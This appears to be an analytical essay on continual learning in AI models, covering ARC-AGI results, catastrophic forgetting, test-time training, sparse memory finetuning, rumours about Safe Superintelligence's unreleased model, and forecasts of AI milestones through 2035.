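Measuring efficiency in actions also leaves out the money spent. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 private games, or about $475 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. The gap could shrink quickly as prices fall, but it matters now for anyone who wants a model to learn a minor task on the job.

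Evidence from actual work is much less impressive. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the models that fell short in Hong's tests at Epoch AI. Poor learning could explain this, but so could a lack of judgement or of the right tools. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a perfect score on the games as a sign that models can now learn continually.

### Why new learning overwrites old knowledge

It might seem easy to let a model keep learning by continuing to train it while people use it. The trouble is that a neural network stores different skills in the same weights. If θ stands for all the weights, one training step on new material changes them to

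θ′ = θ − η∇L_new(θ).

L_new is the model's error on the new material, ∇L_new is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Nothing in this formula refers to what the model already knew. For a small step, the effect on its error at older tasks is roughly

L_old(θ′) ≈ L_old(θ) − η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ).

The last product is positive if the new lesson and the old skills pull the weights in similar directions, which improves the old skills, and negative if they pull in opposite directions, which makes the old skills worse. Once a model has mastered the old tasks, they exert little pull on its weights, but many steps of new training can still move the weights far from the values that worked for those tasks.

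Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. During ordinary training, developers avoid much of it by mixing all the material together, so the model keeps practising every skill. They could also mix old material with new after release, but this is expensive if each of a million customers wants to teach the model something different. Small updates protect old knowledge but teach the model very little. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) explains that overly aggressive updates can also change a model's behaviour and safety limits unpredictably, which gives companies another reason to be cautious.

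### Three ways to make learning last

*Test-time training* changes a model's weights while the model is in use. In the first two ARC benchmarks, each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, and the player must apply the rule to a new grid. A program can make extra examples by rotating or recolouring the ones supplied, then briefly train the model on them before it answers. The foundation that runs the ARC competition reports that this technique scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. In 2025 NVIDIA's team won with 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training and synthetic data with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

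These results show that a small model can learn something useful from very few examples by changing its weights. But such systems normally discard the change after each puzzle, so they avoid forgetting only because they don't accumulate what they learn. They have also lost their lead on these benchmarks. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and large reasoning models can solve such puzzles without changing their weights.

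Another approach gives a model separate fast and slow memories. The model stores new information in a part that changes easily and leaves most of its weights unchanged. Many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus recording recent events and the cortex absorbing them gradually.

Lin and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any piece of text. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that were much more active for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on older general-knowledge questions then fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they taught it the same facts by changing all its weights, and by 71% when they used a common method that trains a small add-on.

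That is a large improvement, but a worker who lost 11% of what they knew with every new batch of facts would struggle to do their job. If the losses compounded, about half the old score would be gone after six batches. The experiment also tested only facts. Learning to edit video requires taste and habits, which may involve much more of the network than a fact does.

The third approach doesn't change the weights. It gives the model written notes and a long context, which is the text it can process at once. In OpenAI's July experiment, the clearest recent result, better handling of the context almost tripled the score. Astra's notes were also unusually good, with a compact shorthand it invented for the objects, rules and unfinished plans in each game. A model can also store a skill as a working program, which doesn't overwrite any other skill. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it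 wrote a route-finder for a maze, added one program for fighting guards and another for predicting their patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened.

Notes are also easy to copy. Agno, which sells software for AI agents, reported in *ARC-AGI Arcade* that a small Google model scored 37 on the public games by itself and 96 with notes written by GPT-5.6. This is a small version of Patel's suggestion to pool what many copies learn. But the figures come from a vendor, and notes about a particular game may just give the model the answers. The foundation has shown that a program that replays human moves can score 100% on the public games.

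Long jobs will test this approach harder than games do. Suppose a model reads and writes 10,000 tokens an hour. In six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, it would process 10 million tokens, 57 times as many as OpenAI's setup could hold at once. A summary would have to leave out nearly everything, and the model would have to predict which details it would need later. Patel's coding assistant had this problem with its summaries. Better notes may solve much of it for work that people can describe in words, but Patel's saxophone comparison is about work they can't describe that way.

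None of these methods has publicly produced a system that gets steadily better at an unfamiliar job over months. A combination of them could still provide most of what is needed, for example if a model worked from notes during the day and trained on the best of them overnight. A forecaster who expects a new principle to be necessary should allow for the chance that ordinary engineering produces such a system first.

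### Safe Superintelligence's unreleased model

In August 2026, some people thought Sutskever's company had already solved the problem, but little was confirmed. Nvidia had invested in July, and Sutskever had described the research as worthy of scaling up. The company had not announced a model or published a method.

The rumours began early in August, when Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns part of Safe Superintelligence, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month, according to 凤凰网. On about 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, wrote that he had just been given access to the most important model release of the year. He didn't name the model, but a16z had backed Safe Superintelligence, so people assumed he meant its model. Later that day the commentator Andrew Curran said that a laboratory outside the leading group had made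 a breakthrough in continual learning, but added that he was passing on unverified rumours.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) went further, citing unnamed experts who said the model apparently updated its weights in real time as it read a document. It also quoted a Toronto researcher who claimed to have used an anonymous company's model that could draw on everything the researcher had written in 15 years. The second claim is weaker support for the first than it seems, because a model with a very large context or a good search tool could draw on those writings without changing its weights.

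The people closest to the company had a reason to sound excited, because a successful model would make their shares more valuable. The release didn't come when they said it would, and by early December there was no sign that Safe Superintelligence had released anything to the public. In late October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described the company by its aims and funding, and mentioned no model. ARC Prize's results up to 20 November included several small laboratories but not Safe Superintelligence. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

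A missed date is weak evidence about whether the research works. Companies often delay products, and Singh cites a count by The Economist in which fewer than 35% of 29 new research laboratories had released a commercial product. The rumours should barely change anyone's estimate of when a human-like learner will arrive. A model that outsiders could test for a few months would be much better evidence than anything investors say about it.

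### What each milestone requires

Even if the learner is still missing, a forecast of dramatic change in 2027 may not contradict Sutskever, depending on what the forecast is about. The table compares his milestone with three others.

| Milestone | What the AI has to do | Does it have to learn on the job? | Recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like learner | Learn any job as well as a person and become superhuman | Yes, by definition | Sutskever's range runs from late 2030 to late 2045 |
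| Automated coder | Be more valuable to a leading AI company than its human software engineers | Only if the work can't be done without it | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Be more valuable to a company than the best human researchers working without AI | Only if the work can't be done without it | 2027 |
| First general AI system, on Metaculus | Pass a two-hour conversation test, exams and programming tests, and assemble a model car | No | Median of October 2032 |

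Metaculus forecasters are predicting when an AI will pass a fixed set of tests. A model could pass all of them with skills it acquired in training and retain nothing from taking them. The dates in the last row may well be late because of the robot requirement.

The two middle milestones depend on how valuable an AI is to AI developers, which have ways to make up for a model's poor learning. One way is to train a new model. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within a little over four months, from July to November. If a company can use what one version learned in its work to train the next every month or two, its models improve with experience even though no single model does. This suits AI research because thousands of copies need the same skills and the company owns all the records of their work.

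Preparing an AI model separately for each job suits a small business badly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, reasoning models can automate a field when they already have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly, but assembling the knowledge and the checks is expensive. If preparing a model for one job costs $10 million and 100,000 people do that job, the cost is $100 per person. If only 50 people do it, the cost is $200,000 per person, and hiring someone is probably cheaper. A human-like learner would remove most of this cost because it could learn the job from the people already doing it.

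Whether the world needs such a learner depends on the outcome. Replacing people in every office job, including rare ones that depend on one employer's habits, probably requires something close to it, but automating most programming doesn't seem to. Research is in between, because good researchers learn from months of failed experiments, but a company can supply a lot of that experience through training. The dangers of powerful AI don't clearly depend on such a learner, since a system could break into computers or help people build weapons using skills it already had.

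### Where the forecasts collide

Sutskever's forecast of a human-like learner in 2035 and Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could both be right, because they are about different things. But both can be right only if superhuman AI research goes eight years without producing a human-like learner.

A rough calculation shows how much that assumes. Suppose the median wait for the discovery, at today's research speed, is 10 years from the end of 2026, and a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027. The table gives the chance that the discovery comes by the end of 2030, about when Sutskever's range begins.

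| Speed of the search from 2028 onwards | Chance of the discovery by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Same as today | 24% |
| 3 times today's | 50% |
| 10 times today's | 88% |

Someone who accepts the 2027 forecast and thinks the near end of Sutskever's range is about right has to believe that AI will speed up this particular search less than about threefold, or that turning the idea into a working learner will take years. Both are possible. The milestone only requires AI researchers to be more valuable overall than human ones, and they might do that by running thousands of competent experiments while having fewer original ideas than the best people.

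In November Lifland and colleagues also gave roughly even odds of AGI before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. Their definition of AGI covers virtually all cognitive tasks. If that includes learning an unfamiliar job, they give roughly even odds that something very like Sutskever's learner will arrive about three years or more before his range starts. He would presumably find that probability far too high.

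Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline forecast now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. He warned readers to be ready for that, and also for the world to still look mostly normal in 2029. In the second case, the automated researcher might be late, or it might have arrived but be having as much trouble improving learning as people have had.
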